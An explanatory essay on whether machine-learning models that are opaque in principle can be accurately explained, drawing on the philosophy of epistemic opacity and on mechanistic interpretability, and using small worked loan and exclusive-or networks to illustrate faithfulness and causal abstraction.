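# Whether models that are opaque in principle can be accurately explained

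## What is opaque in a trained model, and what a model-specific explanation is

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. Email services use these models to filter spam, and banks use them to score loan applicants. Many of the most capable models are neural networks, whose behaviour can depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers and philosophers often call them black boxes because people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot say why one led to the other. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to explain why. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this can never fully succeed for certain models, even with more effort or better access. Whether an explanation of such a model could still be accurate depends on what "opaque" means and what one is trying to explain.

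### How a network turns numbers into a decision

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in successive layers. As Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set it out, a neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function σ, which acts as a threshold:

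h = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A training algorithm sets them, rather than a person choosing each one. It starts from initial values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

Here is an invented network for loan decisions, far smaller than any real one. Its three inputs are income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and years in the current job. It has two neurons in the middle, and the activation function replaces negative sums with zero.

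h₁ = max(0, income − debt + 0.5 × years − 1)

h₂ = max(0, −0.5 × income + debt + years − 2)

score = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 0.5

The bank lends if the score is above zero. The model has eleven parameters, all of them visible. For an applicant with an income of 4, a debt of 3 and two years in the job, both neurons output 1 and the score is −0.5, so the bank refuses the loan.

No single weight on job tenure explains the refusal, because tenure enters the network twice, with opposite effects on the score. With one year in the job instead of two, the same applicant would score 1.5 and get the loan. But for someone with the same income and no debt, an extra year in the job raises the score. The effect of each input depends on which neurons are active, and therefore on all the other inputs.

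Anyone can work this out by hand, since there are only eleven parameters. The calculation is less help in determining what h₂ stands for. It is positive for people whose debt and tenure are high relative to their income, which might be a real pattern among defaulters or an accident of the bank's training records.

Calculating a large network's output by hand would not explain it either, even though researchers have equally complete access to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, rightly find this strange. Researchers know every weight exactly, can compute the output for any input, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can change any internal value at will. It is as if a physicist could see and move every atom in the universe and still did not understand the weather. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable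 Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that examining the training data and all the weights, biases and structure of a deep network will not let anyone understand its specific decisions. Páez connects this with the randomness in how people build and test such networks. That seems the weaker part of the argument, since the small loan network returns the same score every time, as would a version with a billion weights, and the difficulty in both is getting from the arithmetic to a reason for the score.

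### Opaque to whom, and when

The definition that philosophers cite most often comes from Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. It has three terms: a process, a "cognitive agent" X, and a time t. The process is epistemically opaque to X at t just in case there is some epistemically relevant element of it that X does not know at t. (Humphreys reserves "essentially opaque" for the stronger case in which X, given the kind of being X is, could not know them all.)

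This condition is easy to meet, because a single relevant element that X does not know is enough. Humphreys notes in a footnote that readers can construct their own notions of partial and full opacity, and adds that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. It can also vary from person to person. One mathematician may treat a step as essential to a proof, while another finds it too trivial to state.

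So whether the loan network is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it and why. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people differ both in how much they know about a model and in what they want from it. The refused applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. An engineer at the bank may want to know what h₂ responds to, and could know that without knowing what to tell the applicant.

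Opacity also depends on the time. A network that is opaque to an engineer in March may no longer be so in June, after three months of study. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, also requires that the person responsible for the decision be able to survey the steps in a timely manner. By that standard, an analysis that arrives in June comes too late for the loan officer who had to decide in March. A heavier caseload can also make a process more opaque without any change in the model. In Humphreys's own definition, t is only the time at which we assess what a person knows. That reading is better for a question of principle, because the answer should not depend on how busy people are.

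Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, call it inappropriate at best to describe networks as black boxes, because people designed and built them and therefore know both their mechanistic structure and what they are for. They are right about the architecture and the arithmetic. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, people did not design the weights in the same sense, since no one wrote a blueprint for how the network should do its task. In Humphreys's terms, the disagreement is over which elements are relevant. The designers can explain everything relevant to what sort of machine the bank is using, but the design alone is not enough to explain why it scored one applicant at −0.5.

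### Where the ignorance comes from

Humphreys's definition does not specify the cause of the ignorance. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three causes: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms together with the scale that useful applications require.

Some models are opaque because they are secret. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) gives COMPAS as an example of a system that is a black box because its owner restricts access, although its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to understand. A court order could end that kind of opacity, and a good statistics course could end the kind that comes from technical illiteracy. Neither would help with a network whose weights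 are all public and whose readers are all experts.

Scale can cause opacity, but a large system is not necessarily opaque. A telephone directory with a million entries is easy to understand because finding a number requires only one line. Size makes a system opaque when an answer depends on very many elements at once and nobody has a shorter description of what they do together. We cannot tell from a network's parameter count whether such a description exists.

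Opacity also varies in what people fail to understand. Stein and Raidl separate prediction opacity, which concerns the finished function, from learning opacity, which concerns the training process that produced it. Some of what happens in training surprises even the people who design networks, though they have full access to every step. One example is "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones. Because training produces the function, understanding the process would probably help people understand the function. But someone who had studied the loan network's training might know exactly which batch of records pushed the weight on h₂ to −3 and still not know what h₂ responds to. From here on, "opacity" means prediction opacity.

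Beisbart (2026), in a chapter on machine learning and the philosophy of science, suggests either using "opacity" as an umbrella term for all these difficulties or reserving it for one specific problem that explains why people struggle. The narrower use is safer when asking whether accurate explanation is possible. With the broader use, readers can mistake an argument that training is unpredictable, for example, for an argument that nobody can explain the trained network.

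### A decision, a model, or the world

The refused applicant asks about one decision. An auditor asks how the network decides in general, and an economist may ask why people default on loans at all. Each might ask, "Can you explain this model?", but they need different answers.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) treats explaining a whole model and explaining a single outcome as separate problems. The literature usually calls the first kind of explanation global and the second local. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) illustrates the local problem with a system that classifies one image of a skin lesion as malignant and another as benign, without giving the doctor a reason for either classification.

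Páez notes that a true account of a model's general design and purpose is not enough to explain its specific decisions. Nor is a true explanation of one decision enough to explain the model as a whole. "A longer time in the job counted against you" is true of the applicant with the debt of 3 and false of the one without debts, so a person who took what held for either applicant as a general rule would misunderstand the network.

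The economist's question is about the world rather than the network. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, asks when deep networks give people explanatory understanding of real-world phenomena. Many writers deny that they ever do, though some have recently defended the idea. Suppose that h₂ reflects only a quirk in the bank's old records. Then "the score was low because h₂ was active" correctly explains the network but does not explain why anyone defaults. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also make this distinction, seeking explanations of networks themselves and treating the application, such as medical diagnosis, as secondary. This report uses "explanation" in the same sense.

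Opacity alone also does not show that a model's outputs are unreliable, and people can have good grounds to trust an output without having an explanation of it. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can justifiably rely on opaque methods to reconstruct images of black holes, provided that other methods independently check the results.

### Surrogates, attributions and circuits

Explanations of trained models come in many forms, of which three will do for most purposes.

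A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the original and read in its place. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says this is what people usually mean by an "explanation" of a black box. If most of the bank's applicants had been in their jobs for two years, the surrogate might be the rule "refuse anyone whose debt exceeds 70 per cent of income". This rule would match the original model almost exactly for those applicants but give the wrong answer for our applicant with one year in the job.

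A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. One common method listed in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) is to take the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. For the refused applicant, the gradient is 3.5 for income, −5 for debt and −2 for years in the job.

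A circuit is a part of the network's computation that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. In a paper on deep learning, Rabiza defends this mechanistic style of explanation and describes it as finding the components that matter (neurons, layers, circuits, patterns of activation) and working out their roles. In the loan network, one might claim that h₂ and its connections produced the refusal, and test this by setting h₂ to zero. The score then rises to 2.5 and the bank lends.

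### Two meanings of "model-specific"

In the XAI literature, "model-specific" usually describes a method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses the term for methods that use gradients, activations or other internals and so depend on the class of model. Model-agnostic methods use only inputs and outputs. Both can produce the same kind of score. For example, SHAP, a popular technique that divides an output among the input features, has one version that reads the structure of decision trees (TreeSHAP) and another that works on any model (KernelSHAP) (*Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, 2026).

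"Model-specific" can also describe an explanation that is meant to be true of one particular trained model. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) combines the two meanings when it defines model specificity both by how much internal access a method needs and by how specific the explanation is to the model. One meaning can apply without the other, as the loan network shows.

If the bank replaced the network with a table listing the score that the network would give every possible applicant, a surrogate fitted to the network would fit the table equally well, because it was fitted only to the scores. The surrogate can therefore be accurate only about the behaviour that the network and the table share, not about how the network in particular arrives at a score.

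Reading a model's internals does not guarantee an accurate explanation of them either. The gradient method is usually classified as model-specific because it works backwards through the weights. But its output is 3.5, −5 and −2, and anyone could have obtained these figures by changing each input slightly and watching the score. The method uses the model's internals but returns no information about them. So although *Transparent AI* (2025) repeats the common view that model-specific techniques are "generally more precise", that does not establish whether a given explanation is true of the model's workings.

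From here on, "model-specific explanation" means an explanation of one particular trained model that draws on its internals and claims to be true of that model. A method that is model-specific in the usual sense is necessary but not sufficient. The claim about h₂ qualifies because it would be false of the table, which has no neurons. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, sets similar requirements for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that looks for circuits. Under these requirements, an explanation should be about the network, refer to real entities within it, and yield predictions that could fail.

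The prediction from the claim about h₂ was correct. But one could just as well attribute the refusal to h₁ being too small, since setting it to 2 instead of 1 raises the score to 1.5 and the bank lends. Both claims draw on the internals, and both pass their test. What must a model-specific explanation get right to count as accurate? And when a network has billions of parameters rather than eleven, can people always reach such an explanation with enough work, or is some of the opacity permanent?

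## What it means to say that a model cannot be made transparent in principle

Calling a network opaque in principle means that some of its opacity would remain however long an engineer studied it, though the engineer may understand it much better after three months. The usual way to make this precise is Humphreys's notion of essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent to know every relevant element of the process. Unlike his definition of ordinary opacity, this one does not refer to a time, because waiting would not help.

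Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose computations he considered too fast and too complex for any person or team to reproduce or understand in practice. Other philosophers have carried the idea over to neural networks. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), for example, follows him in holding that nobody can know all the factors relevant to how a deep network behaves. The argument seems to need four premises:

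1. A process is transparent to a person only if that person knows every relevant element of it.
2. The relevant elements of a network are its parameters and the calculations it does with them.
3. A large network has more of these than any person could survey.
4. This limit comes from human nature, so effort and better access will not remove it.

Reading time illustrates the point about size. At one parameter a second, a person could read the loan network in eleven seconds. A billion parameters would take about 32 years without sleep, and a trillion about 32,000 years. These figures cover only reading the numbers, not multiplying them. A thousand readers could split a billion parameters equally and finish in under twelve days, but each would have read only a thousandth of the network.

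So no single person can survey a large network parameter by parameter. The other three premises are much easier to doubt.

### Does transparency require a complete survey?

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, split Humphreys's condition in two. They treat the relevant elements of a process as the steps of a justification, and say that a person can fail to know these steps because they lack access to them or cannot survey them. Access fails if, for example, a computer generates and discards the steps too quickly. A justification is surveyable if it is finite in length and someone can check it in finite time, though people differ in how much they can survey. Researchers who have a network's weights on disk have access to everything but cannot survey it.

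Two of Durán and Formanek's own examples suggest that people can often accept a result without surveying every step or case. One is the half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who knows how it works can accept its result without following the current through it each time. The other is that every composite number has a prime factorisation. Mathematicians know this, although nobody could check every number, because one argument covers them all.

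A harder case is the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, use it to work out what people can learn from computers. In 1977 Appel and Haken reduced the theorem to a check on 1,834 graphs (diagrams of points joined by lines), which took a computer over a month. No mathematician can go through the resulting proof step by step, and nobody has yet produced a proof that a person could check without a computer.

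If every step of Appel and Haken's computation is a relevant element, the computation is essentially opaque to all of us. But Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program was doing. At any moment they could in principle have said which graph it was checking and how far it had got, and the check was the same one they would have done by hand. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. Philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge the proof gives. Tymoczko argued in 1979 that it rests on an empirical assumption that computers are reliable, while Burge compared the computer to a mathematician's memory, which one may rely on without testing it first. Duede and Davey side with Burge. Neither view gives a reason to doubt that Appel and Haken could explain how the computer reached its answer.

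Now suppose that a neural network does the same job. In Duede and Davey's version, it has trained on graphs that mathematicians have already sorted into four-colourable and not four-colourable. It has never misclassified one, and after a minute or so it reports that all 1,834 are four-colourable. We might be able to say which graph it was working on at a given moment, but not how it was judging that graph. This would be true even if the network took exactly as many steps as Appel and Haken's program, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference. Appel and Haken had planned their program themselves, so they had a short description of what all the steps were for before the computer took the first one, but nobody has such a description of the network.

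It is therefore too demanding to require that a person know every element of a process. A description that covers them all is enough.

### Which elements are relevant?

Parameters may not be the right elements to count. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, counts an element as relevant if a person can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. A person could explain the same output by citing the magnetisation of the hardware, strings of binary digits or the goal that those strings represent. Zednik adds that many deep networks have learned high-level representations that do not map neatly onto single parameters. He thinks knowing these representations is arguably far more relevant to explaining a network's behaviour than knowing individual weights.

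Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point. Someone whose computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water would end up with a mountain of tape, and would still have to work out how to recognise in it the things a physicist wants to know about, such as temperature or turbulence.

This weakens the argument from size, since there may be few enough high-level representations for a person to learn them all. A pessimist can answer that nobody will ever identify them. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* makes this argument using Creel's 2020 distinction between three levels of transparency. A system is algorithmically transparent if people know the rules it follows, structurally transparent if they can see how its code carries out those rules, and transparent at run time if they can follow what happens on the actual machine. On this view, deep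 networks are not algorithmically transparent, because it is impossible to identify the logical rules by which they turn inputs into outputs.

Saying that a model cannot be made transparent in principle is a much stronger claim than saying that it is large, and it needs a separate reason. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) accepts that networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but holds that we cannot know which algorithm a network implements, because the network develops it by itself during training. It is hard to see why this should follow, since nobody designed the heart either, and physiologists know how it pumps blood. The lack of a designer means that researchers have to discover the rules, and they may find that there are no tidy ones, but it does not alone make the algorithm unknowable.

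### What does human nature rule out?

Durán and Formanek distinguish several meanings of the word "impossible" in Humphreys's definition. If it means logically impossible, hardly anything is essentially opaque, because a person could read a trillion numbers without contradiction. If it means metaphysically impossible, we need a theory of the human essence, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. If it means physically impossible, the answer depends on which physical theory one adopts. Durán and Formanek settle for a common-sense reading, on which a process is essentially opaque if nobody could justify its steps with the finite time, space and mental capacity that people have.

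This is a sensible choice, but it makes "in principle" much weaker than it sounds. Zednik says in a footnote that Humphreys's notion of possibility is practical and depends on a person's time, money and computing power. He concludes that techniques that help people use these resources more efficiently can "reduce the scope of the impossible". Zednik allows that some systems may remain opaque even to the most powerful techniques, but he does not try to say which.

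Whether a model is opaque in principle depends partly on whether people may use tools. If "given the nature of X" excludes instruments and software, then large networks are essentially opaque, but so is much of what science has successfully explained. Physicists know a great deal about atoms, for example, though nobody can see one without instruments. If the phrase allows tools, human nature alone cannot settle the matter, because the answer also depends on what the tools can do. Humphreys seems to accept this in a reply to two critics, Frigg and Reiss. He says the opacity of the relation between a simulation's model and its application would disappear if mathematicians invented functions that solved the simulation's equations directly, an invention that would leave human nature unchanged.

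Greif argues that transparency comes in degrees and rejects a strict division between opacity that engineers can fix and opacity that nobody can. A model can also be more transparent at one level than at another. Some problems have an exact solution that takes too many steps for a person to work through, but people can make models of these problems more transparent by simplifying the models or breaking them into parts. Other problems have no exact solution, and the only way to find out what happens is to compute every step. Greif thinks it makes sense to speak of essential opacity only for these problems. Even then, scientists can use background knowledge and experiments to establish that a model is sound.

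By this test, a trained network seems to be one of the milder cases. The loan network is already an explicit formula for its own output, and so is a network with a billion weights, though such a formula can still be useless to a reader. But once we treat transparency as a matter of degree, the pessimist has to do more than show that people will never know everything about a network. The bank's engineer may need to know only what h₂ responds to, and the pessimist would have to show that the engineer cannot find this out.

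### What makes a network opaque

Writers have attributed opacity to several features of deep networks. Søgaard, whose 2023 analysis Stein and Raidl compare with their own, tested five of them. Søgaard's "inference-opacity" and "training-opacity" correspond roughly to prediction opacity (about the finished function) and learning opacity (about the training), but Søgaard's terms concern only what experts can say on inspection.

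The test is to add one of the features to a model everyone considers transparent, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), and see whether the model becomes opaque.

| Feature | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | The model works with continuous values | No | No |
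| Nonlinearity | Outputs do not rise and fall in proportion to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal variables have no meaning fixed in advance | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training goes through the data in batches, and their order matters | No | Yes, unless training always reaches the same result |

Most of the negative results rest on everyday examples. People understand simple tax systems even though they are nonlinear. Mass combines volume and density, yet it does not confuse anyone the way a hidden neuron is supposed to. But size can be an obstacle. A reader can follow the reason when a classifier calls a short film review positive because eight good words outweigh four bad ones. With thousands of words on each side, nobody could hold the reason in mind, even though each word has one simple weight.

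The results are reversed for incrementality. A network with just two parameters is still training-opaque if training adjusted them over thousands of examples in an order that nobody recorded. But once training is finished, that order has no further effect on what the network does. Søgaard points out that an untrained network could, by chance, start with exactly the weights that another network reached through training. The two would be equally easy or hard to understand.

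The analysis is useful mainly because it rules out mistaken explanations of opacity. A model's size does not settle whether it is opaque in principle, because both definitions concern what experts can say upon inspection. An expert who cannot explain a billion weights by looking at them might do better after a year of experiments. Søgaard treats inference-opacity as something to reduce by finding a smaller description that stays as close as possible to the original. The pessimist and the optimist disagree about how close a small description can get.

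### Is training beyond understanding?

Two arguments from 2026 locate the permanent opacity in training. Stein and Raidl's case begins with the rule by which training usually changes each weight:

new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Here ε is a small number that sets the step size. The slope depends on all the current weights, so a change to one weight can affect the next change to every other. The complex systems that natural scientists study typically have such feedback and are sensitive to small differences at the start. Stein and Raidl illustrate this sensitivity with a simple formula from population biology, xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, and a starting value of 0.52 leads to about 0.996.

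Something similar happens in networks. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, two ways of drawing the initial weights led to test errors that differed by up to 12 per cent. In another, a change to a single training image, too small to see, flipped the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Researchers cannot predict, even roughly, how a given choice will turn out. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because feedback and sensitivity are part of how networks learn. They even suggest that it might be unrealistic to look for ways to reduce opacity other than building interpretable algorithms from the outset.

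That conclusion is broader than the argument for it. Stein and Raidl show that people are bad at predicting what training will produce, but someone who already has the trained network does not need to predict it. If an invisible change to one image yields a different network, both networks are still fixed functions, and the small difference in their training makes neither harder to explain. In practice, though, an explanation of one network may not carry over to the next. Stein and Raidl leave open whether sensitivity to data prevents general explanations of training, and they think that studying it at a coarser level than single weights might be promising.

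*The Opacity of Descent* applies the word "essential" directly to training. On its account, researchers can reason in advance about a network's architecture and the measure of error it should reduce. They cannot foresee what kind of solution training will find, and they understand the network's learned features only after training. This seems right as a description of how engineers work. But an explanation of a specific model is also an understanding reached after training, so the argument implies that such explanations are sometimes possible, which is the point in dispute.

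### Deep opacity is a different problem

The term "deep opacity", from Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), sounds like another name for essential opacity. Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity in a discussion of privacy. Opacity is shallow when the people a system affects do not know what it does, but the institution that runs it could find out. It is standard, or "black box", when the experts do not know either. It is deep when even the experts cannot possibly know.

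Müller gives examples of what even experts cannot know. Before people consent to the release of their data, they would like to know what anyone could ever learn from it, but no expert can tell them. An expert can say what a particular method reveals about a particular dataset, but not what future methods will reveal, or what will emerge when someone combines the data with another source. Organisations have repeatedly released databases they believed to be anonymous, only for someone to find a clever way of identifying the people in them.

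Suppose the bank publishes a table of five loan applicants without their names, and one of them is a lighthouse keeper. Anyone can read the whole table in ten seconds, so it is not opaque in Humphreys's sense. It is still deeply opaque in Müller's sense, because nobody can say what people could learn from it once someone finds a list of the country's lighthouse keepers. Müller's problem arises from future methods, which are also the best reason to hope that a large network can be explained. An argument for deep opacity therefore does not show that a trained network must remain unexplained.

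### Can complexity defeat explanation?

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue against the pessimists that neural networks are explainable, however complex they are. They call their principle the indefeasibility thesis. Erasmus and Brunet later summarized it as the claim that a phenomenon does not become less explainable when its explanation becomes more complex.

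Erasmus and colleagues defend the thesis by going through four philosophical accounts of explanation. The simplest is Carl Hempel's, in which one explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. The loan network's three formulas and the applicant's figures entail a score of −0.5. That score and the bank's rule of lending only above zero entail the refusal. One could replace any of the laws with a hundred smaller laws that jointly imply it, and the deduction would still be valid. For a network with a billion parameters, the explanation would list every weight, connection and input value. Erasmus and colleagues admit that this may be harder to manage or understand, and claim only that it is still an explanation.

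Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that the thesis is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever states and causes produced the output, whether or not anyone knows them. The thesis is false, Páez argues, if it means that someone can always give a true description (an "explanatory text") of those states and causes.

The first half of this seems right, but the reasons for the second half are uneven. Páez says that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, and supports this with the fact that many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data equally well. But anyone who has the file can read which setting this particular network uses. Where people cannot get the file, the obstacle is secrecy. Páez also objects that a list of weights describes one artefact and so lacks the generality that Hempel required of laws. Yet a few pages earlier he compares trained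 models to laws of nature, because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. The remaining reason is the best one. Even with all the weights in view, the layers of nonlinear steps make it very hard to say how the inputs relate to the output. Erasmus and colleagues have already conceded that, however, since they never claimed that the explanation would be easy to understand. (Páez's separate argument, that simplified stand-ins are false and so explain nothing, does not depend on complexity.)

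In another reply, Prasetya (2022) questions the choice of accounts and adds a fifth, the unificationist account, on which an explanation has to bring many phenomena under a common pattern. Prasetya argues that neural networks are not explainable on this account. Complexity matters to it from the start, because a list of a billion separate facts does not unify anything.

So the indefeasibility thesis holds for accounts of explanation that leave out the reader. On those accounts, a printout of the weights, together with the input, explains any output of the network. Few people who ask for an explanation would accept the printout, because they could not use it.

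### Three meanings of "cannot"

If the printout will not do, someone who says that people cannot explain a network might have any of three obstacles in mind.

A network may have no explanation short enough for a person to read. In that case, no pattern in it would let anyone describe what it does in much less space than its weights take up. This would be a mathematical fact about the network, so better tools or cleverer researchers would not change it.

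A short explanation of a network may exist but take too much computation to find. The combination of a safe with a twelve-digit lock fits on one line, but a burglar who tries one combination a second would need about 32,000 years to try them all. The burglar at least knows the combination is right when the door opens. With a network, checking a proposed explanation might also take an impossible amount of computation.

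Or a short, correct explanation may already exist, but people may be unable to grasp it. Suppose a neuron in some larger loan network responds to a real pattern among defaulters for which we have no concept, and no amount of teaching would give us one. "The score was low because this neuron was active" would then be short and true, but it would not help us understand the score.

A model might be opaque in principle because searching for a short explanation of it would take too much computation, because no short explanation exists, or because people could not learn the terms the explanation uses. An argument for one of these claims does not establish the others. Faster computers might make the search feasible, but they could not find a short explanation if none exists. A proof that one exists would not show that people can learn its terms. Counting a network's parameters does not establish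 any of the three claims.

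## What an explanation must match to be accurate

Anyone who says that people cannot find or understand the explanation of a network assumes that correct explanations differ from incorrect ones. They can be hard to tell apart even in a network with only two hidden neurons, such as the loan network. One person could attribute the refusal to h₂ being active and another to h₁ being too small, and each could support this with a successful experiment.

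### The same outputs by different steps

An explanation can match a model's outputs without matching the steps that lead to them. Exclusive-or is a simple function that illustrates this. It takes two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, and its output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two algorithms that compute it:

- Either-not-both: (a or b) and not (a and b)
- One-without-the-other: (a and not b) or (b and not a)

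| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | Output of both algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always give the same output, but none of the four columns of intermediate values is the same as another.

Now suppose that someone has trained a small network to compute exclusive-or, and that it has ended up with these two hidden neurons:

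r = max(0, a − b)

s = max(0, b − a)

The network outputs 1 if r + s is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Behavioural faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation gives the same outputs as the model. We can measure it as the share of inputs on which the two agree. By that measure, both algorithms explain this network perfectly. But only one-without-the-other describes how the network works, because r is 1 exactly when a is 1 and b is 0, s is 1 exactly when b is 1 and a is 0, and no part of the network computes "a or b".

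Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation's steps also match the model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it explanatory faithfulness, and define an explanation E as faithful to a model M over a data distribution D to the extent that the intermediate activations sᵢ that E gives for each layer i closely match the model's own activations xᵢ, for inputs from D. One-without-the-other meets this condition perfectly, since its two intermediate columns are the values of r and s.

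Different weights would reverse the verdict. Suppose a network has the hidden neurons p = a + b and q = max(0, a + b − 1), and outputs 1 if p − 2q is above 0.5. This network also computes exclusive-or. Here q is the same as "a and b". For the four inputs, p is 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it matches "a or b" if we read every value above 0.5 as "yes".

That proviso matters because an explanation in terms of "yes" and "no" can match a network's activations only if we translate between them. The definition does not specify which translations we may use or how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the second point. They adopt Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

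An explanation can be mechanistically faithful without being useful. A complete record of the calculation behind an output matches the network at every step, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it trivial, and it usually helps a reader no more than a printout of the weights.

### Completeness, range, roles and stability

The dispute over the refused loan is easier to settle if we require an explanation to be complete. Each person was right about one neuron but left out the other. The complete explanation is that h₁ was too small to outweigh h₂. In general, researchers who leave a component out of an explanation should be able to show that it made no difference to the behaviour they are explaining.

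An explanation also has to cover the right range of inputs. If we tested the exclusive-or network only on cases where a and b were not both 1, the explanation "it computes a or b" would never fail. This is why the definition of mechanistic faithfulness includes a distribution of data. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) cites work on explanations that appeared faithful on the data researchers had used to find them but failed on other data.

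An accurate explanation must also predict what happens when someone changes part of the network. Being able to read a variable from the activations is not enough, because language models can encode grammatical properties that they do not need for their task. Showing that a change to a component alters the output is not enough either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. If switching off a component lowers performance, the component is relevant, but several accounts of what it does may predict the same drop. The rest of the system may also react to the change. When researchers remove attention heads (components that move information between the words of a text) from a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Neuroscientists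 have a similar problem with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region of the brain immediately stops a bird singing properly, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts its song only temporarily.

Finally, an explanation should be stable. Two researchers looking for the circuit a network uses to recognise crocodiles should find the same one even if one of them has a few more crocodile photographs, but often they do not. Anani and colleagues report that adding or replacing a few equivalent examples can change the result unpredictably. A circuit that changes this way may reflect the particular photographs more than how the network recognises crocodiles.

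### Swapping values between two runs

Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to turn these demands into a single test. Its usual definition goes back to a 2019 paper by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's states under which interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

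Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, in which they take an internal value from one run and put it into another. To check whether r plays the role of "a and not b" in our network:

1. Choose a base input, say (0, 0), and a source input, say (1, 0).
2. Run the algorithm on the source. The value of "a and not b" is 1.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but force "a and not b" to be 1. The other half, "b and not a", is still 0, so the output changes from 0 to 1.
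4. Do the same with the network. On the source, r is 1. On the base, with r forced to 1, r + s is 1 and the output is 1.
5. Compare the two outputs. They agree, so the explanation passes this test.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the outputs agree. Four inputs make 16 pairs. One-without-the-other agrees with the network on all 16, both for r and for s.

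If we instead suppose that r stands for "a or b" and s for "a and b", the outputs agree on only 10 of the 16 pairs for each neuron. For example, with the base (0, 0) and the source (0, 1), the either-not-both algorithm outputs 1, but the network outputs 0 because r is 0 on the source. No other reading of the hidden layer would make either-not-both accurate, because the hidden neurons are in the same state for (0, 0) and (1, 1), while "a or b" is false for (0, 0) and true for (1, 1). So interchange interventions can show that an explanation is inaccurate even when it matches the network's output on every input.

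*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable. The stricter, "constructive" form of causal abstraction therefore divides the network's internal variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a leftover group for whatever the algorithm does not use.

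### Is there one explanation inside each model?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi approach accuracy by asking what kind of thing an explanation should be, and they set four criteria for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability.

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the neural network alone. A chatbot is a larger system that may also include web search, several models and a method of choosing words, and an explanation of the whole would not count.
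- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but fails because there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process from start to finish without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" cites a law. "The atoms vibrate more and so move further apart" describes how a metal rod comes to expand.
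- It is falsifiable, so some possible result would count against it.

The four criteria rule out mere correlations and accounts of what a component is for, among other things, but a false explanation can still satisfy all of them. One example is the claim that our network computes "a or b" in r and "a and b" in s.

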